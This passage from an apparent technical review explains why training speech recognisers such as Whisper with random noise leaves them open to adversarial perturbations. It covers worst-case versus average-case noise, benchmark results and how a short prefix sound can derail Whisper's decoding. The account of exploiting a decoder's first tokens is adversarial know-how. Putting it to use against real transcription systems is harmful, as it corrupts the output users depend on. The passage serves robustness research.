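The gain on the recurrent models was also too small for the Whisper experiment to detect. SpeechBrain's error rate in that experiment changed by about 2.5 points for each decibel of perturbation, so a gain of three or four decibels would have changed it by roughly 8 to 11 points. That is well within the uncertainty of a test on 75 recordings.

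The type of attack also differed. Pizzi and colleagues tested only targeted attacks, which Olivier and Raj found somewhat less effective against the multilingual Whisper models than against SpeechBrain. Training can make it harder to force a chosen transcription without increasing the smallest perturbation that causes any error, which is all an untargeted attack needs.

The main reason is the difference between average-case and worst-case noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain it with a classifier whose right and wrong answers lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Suppose random noise with standard deviation σ in each sample causes an error with probability μ. The distance from the clean input to the nearest error is then

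$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so *d* is 2.33σ. The noise itself is much larger, because it spreads over all *n* samples and has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Only the small part of it that points towards the boundary can cause an error. An attacker puts the whole perturbation in that direction and needs less by a factor of

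$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{n}}{d} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2.33}$$

Ten seconds of speech sampled at 16 kHz has 160,000 samples. If random noise as strong as the speech causes an error one time in a hundred at that length, a computed perturbation with 1/172 of the amplitude, or 45 dB below the speech, is enough to cause one.

Suppose training then doubles the amplitude of random noise that the model can tolerate, a gain of 6 dB. By the same formula, the attacker's perturbation also has to double, from 45 to 39 dB below the speech. The model now works noticeably better in a noisy room, but the attack is still faint. Training with noise can therefore help against both random noise and adversarial perturbations and still leave the model easy to attack.

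The 45 dB is only an illustration, because a recogniser chooses among many words and its boundaries are not flat. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar relationship holds for boundaries that curve gently. They also considered an attacker limited to a random 1% of the possible directions, who needs a perturbation about ten times the smallest possible one. For the ten-second recording, this is still far smaller than random noise would have to be.

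Both studies tested image classifiers. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, training with random noise increased tolerance of random noise more than it increased the distance to the nearest error, while adversarial training did the reverse. More data may not have the same effect as added noise. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) approximated training on unlimited data in an artificial image task and still found adversarial errors almost everywhere. Adding random noise during training removed most of them.

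In *Speech Robust Bench*, Whisper's advantage shrinks as the noise is fitted more closely to the recording. On LibriSpeech, a universal perturbation raised Whisper large-v2's WER by 3.4 points and Wav2Vec2 Large's by 29.0, but perturbations computed for each recording raised both models' WER by almost the same amount. On TED talks, Wav2Vec2 did better against both kinds of perturbation. DeepSpeech did far worse than Whisper base with background noise, but the per-recording attack raised its WER by 62.9 points, compared with 96.7 for Whisper base.

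### Why context repairs a word but can lose a sentence

A decoder that uses context seems to matter more when only part of a recording is damaged. For example, noise might cover the last word of "turn off the kitchen lights" so that the remaining sound fits "bites" three times as well as "lights". If "lights" is a thousand times as likely as "bites" after "turn off the kitchen", the combined odds still favour "lights" by more than 300 to one. A real decoder combines the same two kinds of evidence, though not by multiplying two separate scores. This may partly explain why perturbations made for Wav2Vec2 hardly affected Whisper small in *Hearing the Unspoken*.

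The same calculation can lead the decoder to the wrong output when the context is wrong. Suppose an attack has made the text so far look like a finished transcript, so that stopping is 10,000 times as likely as another word. Even if perfectly clear speech then favours the next word by 100 to one, stopping is still 100 times as likely. A short sound before the speech can cause this because the first tokens have no correct text before them to counteract the attack, and every later token depends on them.

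Whisper's first tokens also specify the language and task, or indicate that there is no speech. An error in these tokens can affect every word, whereas a wrong word in the middle leaves the settings and earlier text unchanged. Errors can also carry over into later segments, because Whisper processes long recordings 30 seconds at a time, can use the previous segment's text as context, and uses its predicted timestamps to decide where the next segment starts.

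CTC models have no such chain of tokens, which may be why the GhostPrefix sounds damaged the rest of their transcripts less than Whisper's.

Context can also lead a model to write a correct word that the audio does not support. When Lebryk and colleagues silenced spoken numbers in LibriSpeech recordings, the models most prone to this still wrote the right number about 40% of the time. They did so less often on new recordings, so part of the effect came from prior exposure to the benchmark. Adding eight seconds of ordinary parliamentary speech to the end of a clip could also change how a model transcribed earlier words. This happened with Parakeet as well as with models that have larger decoders, which suggests that the encoder can let one part of a recording affect how the rest is transcribed.
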